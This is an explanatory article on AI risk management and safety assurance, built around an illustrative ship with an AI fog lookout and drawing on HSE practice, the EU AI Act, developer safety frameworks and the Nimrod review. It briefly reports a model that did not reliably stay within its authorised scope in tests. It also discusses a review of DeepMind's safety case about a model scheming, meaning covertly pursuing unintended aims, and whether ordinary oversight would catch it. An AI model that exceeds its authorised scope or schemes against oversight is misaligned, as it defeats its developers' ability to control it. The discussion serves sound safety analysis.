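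To apply this to the ship, suppose it makes 1,000 voyages a year, every collision with a small craft kills one person, and 200 people who paddle in the harbour share the danger equally. The team estimated a collision on 1 voyage in 100,000 but couldn't rule out 1 in 1,000. The order to slow down in fog prevents nine in ten collisions. All these figures are illustrative.

| Chance of a collision per voyage | A kayaker's yearly risk without the order | With the order |
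|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |

The ship meets the public limit even without the order on the lower estimate, but exceeds it even with the order on the higher one. A fixed limit is therefore a clear test only when the estimate is reliable or far from the limit. Without the order, the ship would exceed the limit if collisions were just over twice as likely as the team's best guess.

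A safety margin helps with this. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires one to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, changes that occur afterwards, and safeguards that might fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models often leave out such margins.

Some people's risk can also be much higher than the average. If 20 of the 200 kayakers train at dusk and bear half of the total risk, each of them has a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000 on the lower estimate, well over the limit. HSE therefore has companies assess the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed.

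Critics object that fixed limits encourage unrealistic worst-case estimates and lead to needless expense. HSE also admits that its limits seldom decide a case, because most British industries are much safer than the limits require. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related work died on the job.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, an owner who has met a limit may still have to reduce the risk further. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. An owner may therefore have to take a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves.

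Suppose a second person on watch costs the ship's owner $1,000 per voyage and prevents half of the collisions with small craft. At $20 million per collision, the benefit depends heavily on how likely collisions are. If the chance is 1 in 20,000 per voyage, the second person saves an average of $500. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis would reject the measure, but a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the cost is ten times the benefit, and the owner would have a better case for refusing. (These figures are illustrative too.)

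HSE has no formula for how much disproportion is "gross", though it thinks that the factor should rise with the risk. It ignores whether a particular company can afford a measure, so a struggling owner can't offer kayakers less protection than a rich one. Where several measures pass the test, the owner has to choose the one that leaves the lowest risk, even if another is much cheaper. (HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its guidelines on reasonable practicability, but that it didn't intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.)

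According to HSE, this bias towards safety partly makes up for imprecise estimates. But a factor of two or even ten is too small to cover the hundredfold uncertainty about the ship, so somebody still has to decide which estimate to act on. If the estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right, the second person would save $10,000 per voyage and would clearly be worth hiring.

Inspectors can usually avoid such calculations by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice, but an AI lookout may be too new for established practice to exist.

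### Comparison with the existing system

Another rule permits a new system if it is at least as safe as the one it replaces. European transport regulators call this GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". The rule is attractive because nobody has to define a tolerable level of risk in the abstract, and it doesn't hold a new machine to a standard that people have never met.

Suppose a crew without the camera misses 10% of small boats in fog. With the camera, an alert crew misses 4%, but a crew that trusts the alarm too much misses 28%. The camera therefore passes only with the alert crew. To use this rule, the team has to know how the crew will behave and how well the old system performed. If the team knows little about either, the comparison is unreliable. The old system may also have been unacceptable all along.

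AI developers increasingly compare a model's risk with a baseline, but their baselines vary and include human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide growing risk. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, every increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its starting level, which a comparison with a fixed baseline would show.

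### Precaution

The precautionary principle is for cases where nobody can confidently estimate the risk, which the other rules require. At a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. HSE applies the principle to safety when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, but the evidence is too uncertain to assess the likelihood and consequences properly.

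Precaution can stop short of a ban. HSE constructs credible scenarios and regulates as if they were true. For instance, it may treat a chemical that might cause cancer as one that does. Until someone has counted the kayaks, the ship's owner could similarly plan for a collision on 1 voyage in 1,000.

The usual objection to precautions is that they have dangers of their own. A ban on one solvent may lead factories to use a worse one, and a ship that slows down in a busy channel may get hit from behind. HSE therefore examines how each option would affect other risks. The argument for precaution is strongest when the measure is cheap, reversible and unlikely to create a comparable danger.

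### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must then reduce these risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

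Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and then give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. They can't use a warning in the manual in place of a feasible change in design. Read literally, "technically feasible" is stricter than the British test because it doesn't include cost.

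Judging the overall risk as well as each hazard prevents the familiar evasion of dividing a large risk into hazards that each look small enough to accept. If a person faces 50 separate hazards, each with a 1 in a million chance of killing them in a year, their total yearly risk of death is about 1 in 20,000.

But Article 9 doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk or specify who judges it. Because the duty falls on the provider, the company that wants to sell the system will usually make the first judgment. The article also barely addresses weak knowledge, beyond requiring providers to reconsider risks using data gathered after sale.

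The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts

Legal 500 reports that the reasons given in the recitals for the postponement are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system on the market before the date the rules apply to it will generally come under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes a former negotiator of the Act who warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. Companies therefore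 have an incentive to release their riskiest systems early.

The Act leaves marine equipment largely to separate legislation, so Article 9 may not apply directly to the ship's camera. The owner would still be wise to judge both the risk from each hazard and the total risk.

### Five options for the ship in fog

HSE describes "paralysis by analysis" as putting off a decision with the excuse that more information is needed. An owner who can't tell whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 has at least five options.

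| Option | On the illustrative ship | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the risk | Count small craft and watch crews for two months | The answers could change the decision | Studying protects nobody if the ship sails as usual in the meantime |
| Narrow the operating conditions | In fog, avoid the water where the club trains | The ship and the kayaks rarely meet, however badly the model works | Kayakers may paddle elsewhere, and the detour may be impossible at low tide |
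| Add a barrier | Slow down in fog | It works whether the model or the crew is at fault | Officers under pressure to arrive on time may ignore the order |
| Release in stages | Fit the alarm to one ship before the rest of the fleet | A mistake endangers fewer people | The first kayakers bear the risk, and a few voyages reveal little about rare collisions |
| Stop | Stay in port in fog | The risk disappears even if the worst estimate is right | The cargo may go by lorry, and lorries kill people too |

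Staged release needs particular care because a short trial can put lives at risk without revealing the danger. If the true chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 per voyage, a trial of 50 voyages has about a 5% chance of killing someone and about a 95% chance of ending without a collision, which would falsely reassure everybody. The owner should introduce the order to slow down first, which cuts the chance of a death to about 0.5%, and judge the trial by near misses and silenced alarms rather than by the absence of collisions.

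The order isn't enough by itself. If the higher estimate is right, the measures have to prevent 98% of collisions to bring a kayaker's yearly risk down to 1 in 10,000, and slowing down prevents only 90%. The best choice is probably for the ship to avoid the club's water in fog during the two months of the study, or stay in port if there is no other route, and slow down in fog everywhere else. It could then return to its usual route at reduced speed if the counts and the crew's behaviour support the lower estimate, but the detour would become permanent if they support the higher one.

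Stopping for two months is much easier to defend to an owner than stopping indefinitely. The study sets an end date for the restriction, which protects people in the meantime. As with any other test, the evidence still has to be worth more than it costs.

### How AI developers have decided

Developers of advanced AI have faced similar choices with less quantitative evidence. Many set thresholds for a model's capabilities and add safeguards when it reaches one. In OpenAI's framework, a model broadly counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk, since the danger also depends on who has access to the model and what they want to do with it.

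In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biological and chemical risks to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold. It took the same precaution for cyber risks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

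In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and restricted its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

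In each case OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model was dangerous. This makes sense when one error would do much more harm than the other. Safeguards on a model that is less capable than its developer fears will needlessly frustrate some honest biologists and security researchers, but if the model is more capable and has no safeguards, somebody may use it to cause a disaster. With Astra, the precaution looks well founded, because a formal designation replaced the doubt within a month.

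OpenAI itself set the thresholds, judged the evidence and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Restricting access was also a decision to proceed, with a barrier in place. The company later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

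Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. The AI policy publication Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change because of competition. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the pause may make nobody safer.

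The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't remove a danger that its rivals also create. But every developer without a clear lead can make the same argument, so all of them may continue at a level of risk that none would choose alone. If two ferry companies each refuse to slow down in fog because the other won't, kayakers need a regulator that can make both slow down. For a similar reason, HSE refuses to consider what a company can afford, so that competition stays fair. No regulator can yet impose limits on AI developers worldwide.

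Even after the change, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). But without the pledge, outsiders have less basis for predicting when it will pause or for objecting when it doesn't.

### When interests conflict

All these rules depend on adding up and comparing risks, which becomes difficult when the interests differ in kind. For example, the owner wants to keep pictures of people on the quay for retraining, so better detection conflicts with those people's privacy.

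The team should first check how much of the conflict is real. Suppose, for illustration, that retraining on the full footage would raise the detection rate in fog from 60% to 70%, and that retraining on footage with the people blurred would raise it to 69%. If an alert crew overlook one in ten of the boats that the model misses, using the full footage instead of the blurred footage would prevent one unnoticed boat for every 1,000 that the ship meets in fog. Blurring would resolve nearly the whole conflict, which would make it close to what Z-Inspection calls a false dilemma.

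Some critics would object to doing this calculation at all, because they think rights should not be traded against benefits. If enough small gains could outweigh a right, spying on one person might be justified because the system saved a million passengers one minute each. The right would give that person no real protection, since the number of passengers can always grow. HSE recognises a version of this view, in which everybody has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

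Ziosi and colleagues also point out that methods for combining risks work best when harms have a common measure, which discrimination, loss of privacy and physical injury don't obviously have. Some risk managers accept an increase in one risk if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. On the ship, that could mean accepting more danger to kayakers in return for fewer crew injuries, even though the kayakers never agreed to this.

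The objection is most convincing against trading one person's basic protection for other people's convenience. It is less helpful when two rights conflict, such as the privacy of people on the quay and a kayaker's right to life. European law allows limits on many rights, including privacy, but the limits must have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate.

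A team can follow the same order by first ruling out options that violate a right outright, however large the benefit. It then asks whether a less intrusive option would achieve nearly as much, and compares costs and benefits only among the remaining options. If the owner still wants the unblurred footage for the sake of one boat in 1,000, they should have to defend that choice to the people in the footage.

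### Naming who is responsible

Several people can take part in a decision without any of them owning the risk. On 28 October 2026 the EU published a report on this problem, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The Code requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to allocate four responsibilities, to which the ship's owner might appoint these people:

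| Responsibility | On the illustrative ship |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A board member checks that the company is managing the danger from fog |
| Risk ownership | The fleet manager manages that danger and answers for it |
| Risk support and monitoring | A safety officer advises the fleet manager and tracks near misses |
| Risk assurance | An auditor outside the fleet manager's department tells the board whether the arrangements work |

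The Code also requires providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The Commission's report interprets these duties, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a checklist for allocating the four responsibilities.

A company can easily claim to have defined who is responsible for each risk without doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chipmaker Nvidia 50% for defining who owns each key risk. Nvidia says in its framework that it has clearly defined roles and responsibilities, but it doesn't identify any risk owners.

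Responsibility can also become too widely shared. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on who should address each of 24 AI risks. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, ability to act and causal influence, so a high rating could mean that a group caused a problem or merely that it could help solve it. The results don't show who should decide when a developer and a regulator disagree.

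The fleet manager owns the risk for the ship only if she can keep it in port. If she needs permission from a sales director whose bonus depends on punctual deliveries, the sales director owns the risk.

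## Keeping the assurance valid as the system changes

When the fleet manager lets the ship sail in fog, she relies on evidence about one version of the model, one group of officers and one harbour. All three will change. If the owner retrains the model every month, it will go through about 60 versions before a five-year certificate expires, but only the first was tested for the certificate. A later version can miss different boats from the first, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

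Revising a safety argument is an older idea than AI. The Piper Alpha inquiry wanted such arguments updated "at regular intervals and on the occurrence of a major change of circumstances", as McGeorge and Glomsrud note in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024). People on an oil platform will probably notice a major change, such as a new gas compressor. Changes to an AI-enabled system can be much harder to see, and many of them happen without any retraining:

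- A marina opens near the ship's route, and the camera meets paddleboards for the first time.
- Salt scratches the lens. Detection in clear weather falls from 99% to 97% (an illustrative figure), which sounds trivial but triples the number of missed boats.
- New officers arrive from a ship with a better alarm and trust this one's silence too much.
- The camera's maker sends out an update that sharpens the picture, so the model receives images unlike those it learned from.

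### A row for every claim

To notice such changes, the team can keep a table with a row for each claim. Each row lists the evidence for the claim, the assumptions the evidence depends on, an indicator that would show the claim failing, a threshold, an owner and an action. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats connecting claims to evidence and assumptions as an open research challenge. A spreadsheet would be a decent start for one ship.

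The claim "the ship can navigate safely in fog" is too vague to monitor, so the team first makes it specific. The figures in this row are illustrative.

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In fog, the ship keeps at least 50 metres away from small boats |
| Evidence | Stopping trials, checks of the visibility sensor, crew trials in fog |
| Assumptions | Officers obey the order to slow down and leave the alarm on, and the visibility sensor reads correctly |
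| Indicators | Misses in 20 unannounced encounters a month with an empty kayak that carries a tracker; minutes above the fog speed limit; silenced alarms |
| Thresholds | Three missed kayaks in a month, five minutes above the limit on any voyage, or one silenced alarm |
| Owner | The fleet manager, who can keep the ship in port |
| Action | Avoid the kayak club's water in fog from the next voyage, or stay in port if there is no other route, until someone has found and fixed the cause |

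The speed and alarm logs can show that an assumption is failing before the ship gets too close to anyone. Several of the research frameworks surveyed in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) work on a similar principle, and one uses monitors to detect departures from the designers' assumptions.

The threshold of three missed kayaks is calculated from the earlier illustrative figures, in which an alert crew and the alarm together miss 4% of small boats in fog and a complacent crew misses 28%. If the encounters are independent, the alert crew will miss three or more out of 20 in about 4% of months, which means a false alert roughly every two years. The complacent crew will miss that many in about 95% of months. A threshold of one miss would detect complacency almost every time, but it would also produce a false alert for the alert crew in more than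 half of all months, and the fleet manager would soon stop believing the alerts.

### Retraining for a new port

If the ship starts to call at a second port and the engineers retrain the model on pictures from there, the team can check its rows for evidence that depended on the old model.

| Claim | Old evidence | New work |
|---|---|---|
| The ship can stop within 300 metres at harbour speed | Still good | None, unless the new port has stronger currents |
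| The visibility sensor reads correctly | Still good | A quick check against markers in the new port |
| The model finds 60% of small boats in fog | No longer applies | Tests on foggy images from both ports |
| The crew miss fewer than 1 small boat in 10 in fog | Doubtful, because the crew now respond to a different pattern of alarms | Trials in both ports |
| False alarms delay the ship by less than ten minutes a week | No longer applies | A month of the ship's log |
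| The owner deletes pictures of people within a day | Perhaps already false | Find out how long the owner kept the new training pictures |

The engineers could easily overlook the last row, since it has nothing to do with how well the model performs. The lawyer probably wouldn't.

Now suppose the team treats the retraining as a minor change, keeps all its old evidence and checks only that the average detection rate has not fallen. These are the illustrative results in fog:

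| Version | Old port | New port | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| After retraining | 50% | 80% | 65% |

The average has risen by 15 points, so the new version goes on the ship. But in the old port, the model now misses 50% of small boats instead of 40%. The share that nobody notices rises from 4% to 5% with an alert crew, and from 28% to 35% with a complacent one. Kayakers there face 25% more unnoticed encounters, an increase that nobody decided to accept. The trade might be worthwhile, because the unnoticed share in the new port falls from 6% to 2% with an alert crew. The owner might also avoid the trade by running the old version in the old port, but would then have to maintain two models.

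*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests evidence for such changes, including comparisons between versions, regression tests (which check that a new version can still do what the old one did) and controls for returning to the old version. The team should run both versions on the same images. If it tests each version on a different set of 100 foggy images from the old port, a fall from 60 boats found to 50 could easily be chance. On the same 100 images, the team might see that the new version missed 15 boats the old one found and found five the old one missed, which is harder to explain as chance. The team also needs fresh images from time to time, or the engineers will tune the model to the test.

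A sensible rule is to call a change minor only if none of the evidence for the assurance claims depends on the part that changed. The person who wants to release the new version shouldn't make that judgement alone. The team should also compare each version with the one it originally assured, so that the baseline stays fixed.

### AssuranceOps and the ETSI specification

Reviewing the table by hand after every release would soon exhaust the team. Many companies already automate much of the training, testing, releasing and monitoring of models, a practice called machine learning operations (MLOps). DNV's 2026 AssuranceOps proposal would connect the assurance case to this automated process. The pipeline would supply test results and monitoring data to the case, and engineers would use the case to identify what the system has to withstand and which conditions to test. The team would review the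 affected claims whenever there was a new version, a detected problem or new evidence.

DNV argues that MLOps alone shows whether a model runs reliably but typically leaves open questions such as which evidence is still valid after an update. DNV also expects AssuranceOps to save money, because the team would reassess only the affected modules instead of recertifying the whole system.

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets out a more detailed scheme. The provider gathers the requirements that apply to a system, from laws to company policies, and identifies the risks of not meeting them. It then turns these into metrics with thresholds. Software collects the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and reports whether the system still conforms. ETSI proposes this as a way to comply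 with the EU AI Act, but acknowledges that the Act doesn't explicitly require it.

| | AssuranceOps | TS 104 008 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | An up-to-date argument that people can rely on the system | An up-to-date status for conformity with stated requirements |
| Triggers | Changes, detected problems and new evidence | Scheduled reviews and updates, or events such as data drift, worse performance and security anomalies |
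| Measurements | Any evidence that bears on a claim, including simulations and risk analysis | Mostly automated metrics, each traceable to a requirement |
| Thresholds | None prescribed | The provider sets them and justifies them by the system's use and context |
| Who judges | Not specified | The provider, an outside auditor or a certification body |

In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own results and records its own status. In an outside assessment, an independent body examines the results and evidence, and a certification body can then issue or revoke a certificate. The outside assessors may still depend heavily on the provider, which chooses the metrics and runs the measurements. An auditor who only checks whether the numbers fall below the thresholds will not notice if the provider measured the wrong thing, so the earlier review, in which stakeholders approve the metrics and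 thresholds, is more important.

ETSI requires that approval once at the start and again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or the requirements. Every new model triggers a measurement, so the software would still test the ship's retrained model. But if nobody called the new port a significant change, the software would use metrics that people had approved for the old port.

One of ETSI's worked examples also shows why each row needs an action. An invented company uses a system to forecast demand for an online shop, and its data drifts past the threshold. The report marks the system as temporarily non-conformant and sets an eight-day deadline for retraining, but does not restrict its use in the meantime. That may be fine for warehouse stock levels, but a ship with a failing lookout needs a restriction before its next voyage.

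Neither scheme comes with evidence that it prevents harm. DNV reports no trial of AssuranceOps, and both of ETSI's worked examples are invented. An earlier scheme of similar design was piloted with two cloud services that banks used to exchange sensitive data with regulators, and the certifying body issued a certificate. The pilot showed that the technology could run, but not that it would catch a dangerous change in a trained model. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes other work that connects pipelines to certification, so the idea has support beyond DNV and ETSI.

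A better trial would make known changes to a working system and count how many the monitoring caught. It could also measure how long outdated claims stayed in force. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) proposes a measure called "invalidation latency" for testing whether accountability holds up as systems change.

### Fitting the suppliers' claims together

The savings DNV hopes for depend on modular assurance, in which each party states its assumptions (A) and what it guarantees if they hold (G). McGeorge and Glomsrud call the pair (A, G) a contract. The supplier argues in its own module that G follows from A, using whatever methods suit its field. A separate module for each connection then shows that one component's guarantees satisfy another's assumptions.

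Without the second kind of module, two sound components can make an unsafe ship. Here are two illustrative contracts for clear weather:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The lens is clean | A warning by the time a small boat is 250 metres ahead |
| Automatic stopping | A warning at least 350 metres ahead | The ship stops at least 50 metres short of the boat |

Both suppliers have excellent evidence, and both guarantees are true. But the ship needs 300 metres to stop, so if the warning comes at 250 metres, it will hit the boat and stop 50 metres beyond it. Testing either component more thoroughly would not help, but comparing the warning distance with the stopping distance reveals the problem in seconds. The owner could buy a better camera or slow the ship down until it can stop within 200 metres. If stopping distance grows with the square of speed, that means going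 about 18% slower.

Some mismatches are harder to see. The alarm's supplier might assume that officers keep a full lookout, while the company that trains the officers assumes that the alarm will catch whatever they miss. The team can expose this mismatch by asking what the alarm is guaranteed to detect in fog, which is much less than everything the officers might miss.

Contracts also limit the work needed after a change. If the owner replaces the camera, the team has to assure the new camera and recheck its connections. The arguments for the other components can stay as they are, as long as the new camera's guarantees still satisfy those components' assumptions.

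*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) applies this to the ferry project. It gives overall responsibility to the component that makes decisions, which must therefore allow for the limits of the components that perceive and act. It also calls for a check that no component assumes more than another guarantees. This check would have caught the problem with the 350 metres, but the paper unfortunately leaves out its steps for lack of space.

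Comparing contracts only checks assumptions that somebody has written down. If the camera and the radar display share a power supply and neither contract mentions it, every connection may pass. Automation doesn't remove this limit. ETSI lets a provider's software query a supplier's conformity status, which is useful when a supplier changes something without telling anyone. But a monthly query would still show the alarm in the table as conforming, because it does exactly what its supplier promised.

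### How monitoring fails

Teams tend to monitor what is easy to count. ETSI accepts only requirements that can be turned into metrics, and its assessment excludes risks that the provider has accepted. Automation needs rules of this kind, but a harm that is hard to measure may get no indicator, and an accepted risk can grow without anyone reassessing it.

A convenient metric can also hide a change. The demand forecaster in ETSI's example uses the population stability index, which compares the share of data in each category before and now:

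PSI = sum of (share now − share before) × ln(share now ÷ share before)

By a common rule that ETSI cites, a value below 0.1 means the data is stable. Suppose kayaks rise from 0.1% to 1% of the objects that the ship's camera sees, and everything else forms a single second category. The index is then about 0.02. The dashboard would report stable data even though kayaks had become ten times as common. Counting kayaks separately would reveal the change at once, but somebody has to know that kayaks matter. (These shares are illustrative.)

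Rare harms cause a different problem, because nearly every month passes without one. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) presents a rule for updating confidence in a claim while the system runs. The rule raises confidence when an indicator shows no violations and lowers it promptly when one occurs. It was demonstrated in a simulation of a car that detects construction cones, which are common enough for an absence of violations to be informative. Collisions in fog are too rare for that. Even if the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 per voyage, about 92% of months (83 voyages each) will pass without a collision, so a rule that counted collisions would keep raising confidence in a dangerous ship. The staged encounters with an empty kayak are far more informative. A month without fog should not raise confidence in the fog claim.

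People also stop responding to alerts that are usually false. If the owner checks 20 indicators a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alert, there will be about 73 false alerts a year. If two real problems occur and each causes one alert, only 2 of the 75 alerts will be real, a far worse ratio than the one the Copenhagen dispatchers faced. To reduce false alerts, the owner could monitor fewer things or require several bad readings in a row. The report on the demand forecaster cites three consecutive days above the threshold. Waiting three days is reasonable if a lens is wearing slowly, but too long if an alarm has been silenced.

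Finally, the monitoring may produce plenty of evidence that nobody interprets. Dykstra warns that AI tools now generate material faster than reviewers can absorb it, and that a plausible explanation can take the place of evidence. ETSI describes a "living certificate", for which the provider's computers send evidence to those of the certification body, which could then renew or revoke the certificate automatically. Such a system would react quickly to bad results but might not check whether good results are accurate. If the log shows no silenced alarms for three months, the officers may be behaving well, or the logger may have stopped working. To find out, the fleet manager could have someone silence an alarm while the ship is in port and see how long it takes for anybody to call.

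## Reviewing a finished assurance case

Suppose the owner sends the ship's assurance case to the port authority, which has to decide whether to let the ship enter in fog. The authority asks a reviewer who had no part in the work to judge the case. She has never sailed on the ship and can't repeat every test.

The reviewer should write down how she thinks the ship could hurt somebody before she opens the assurance case. Reading the owner's list of dangers first will make it harder for her to think of others. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed a public safety case (an assurance case about safety) in which Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each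 spent about a day a week on it for three months.

### Seven questions for the owner

The reviewer can then ask the owner seven questions. She should ask them in order, because a bad answer to an early one may justify returning the case before she spends weeks on the rest. The answers here are illustrative.

| Question | A poor answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim, and under which operating conditions does it hold? | "The ship is safe in normal conditions" | After any accident, the owner could say that conditions weren't normal |
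| Who was on the team? | A list of eight job titles | Nobody can tell from it whether any of them knew the harbour or changed anything |
| Which risks did the team exclude, and why? | "Kayaks are outside the scope" | The owner has repeated the exclusion without giving a reason |
| Which assumption is the weakest? | "We have verified them all" | Some are always weaker than others, so the team probably hasn't compared them |
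| What counter-evidence did the team look for? | "We found none" | The team may not have looked |
| Who disagreed, and about what? | "The team was unanimous" | The dissenters may have given way or left |
| What would make the owner withdraw the ship? | "A serious accident" | Somebody has to get hurt first |

The reviewer can't answer the questions about the team and its disagreements from the paperwork alone. They should also talk to a few members, such as the human factors specialist and the kayaker, without the owner present.

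Vague claims can waste a lot of a reviewer's time. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This let them continue, but a reviewer who fills such a gap is partly judging her own claim. The port's reviewer should require the owner to fill any such gap in writing.

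Exclusions need care where two categories of risk overlap. DeepMind's safety framework separates misuse by people from misalignment of the model, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming. On the ship, the security specialist may have covered intruders and the navigator may have covered fog, without anyone covering an intruder who switches off the alarm in fog.

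Looking for counter-examples helps reviewers find the weakest assumption. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans, because people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found little support for this beyond a short comparison with human employees, and two cases seem to contradict it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

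Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would go unnoticed, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But the cases show that ordinary checks can miss a single disastrous change, which is enough to put the assumption in doubt. The port's reviewer could similarly ask other shipping companies whether a crew with a working alarm has ever missed a boat in fog.

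She should also ask how closely the tests resemble real use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues thought DeepMind's results gave moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't robustly show such stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks this ability in deployment.

The question about withdrawal matters most when the developer is trying to change the system. Developers have reason to increase a model's situational awareness because it makes the model more useful, but DeepMind argues that a model would also need it to cause severe harm. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The ship's owner could cite the thresholds it already monitors, such as three missed test kayaks in a month.

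Finally, the reviewer should separate faults in the argument from faults in its format, because an owner could correct every format fault without making the ship any safer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list both kinds. One of their format objections is that DeepMind's argument contains an "or", which breaks the conventions of a notation that Bloomfield helped to develop.

### The Nimrod safety case

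On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot pipe. The defence secretary asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

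BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training firm's reprint of the review's executive summary, states that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had accepted this conclusion before they began, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

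The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the air force began to use its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s. At most half of the record therefore covered the aircraft in its current form, and only a few years covered its current use.

A reviewer could have found the main faults with simple checks:

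| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" | Count the entries in the hazard log |
| The fatal fire hazard, H73, was one of these, and the ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable" | Ask for the evidence behind the rating of every hazard that could destroy the aircraft |
| The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part, and very few knew that the safety case existed | Phone the base |
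| QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports | Ask QinetiQ which report convinced it, and why |
| A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and people failed to heed the warning | Compare the incident records with the hazard log |

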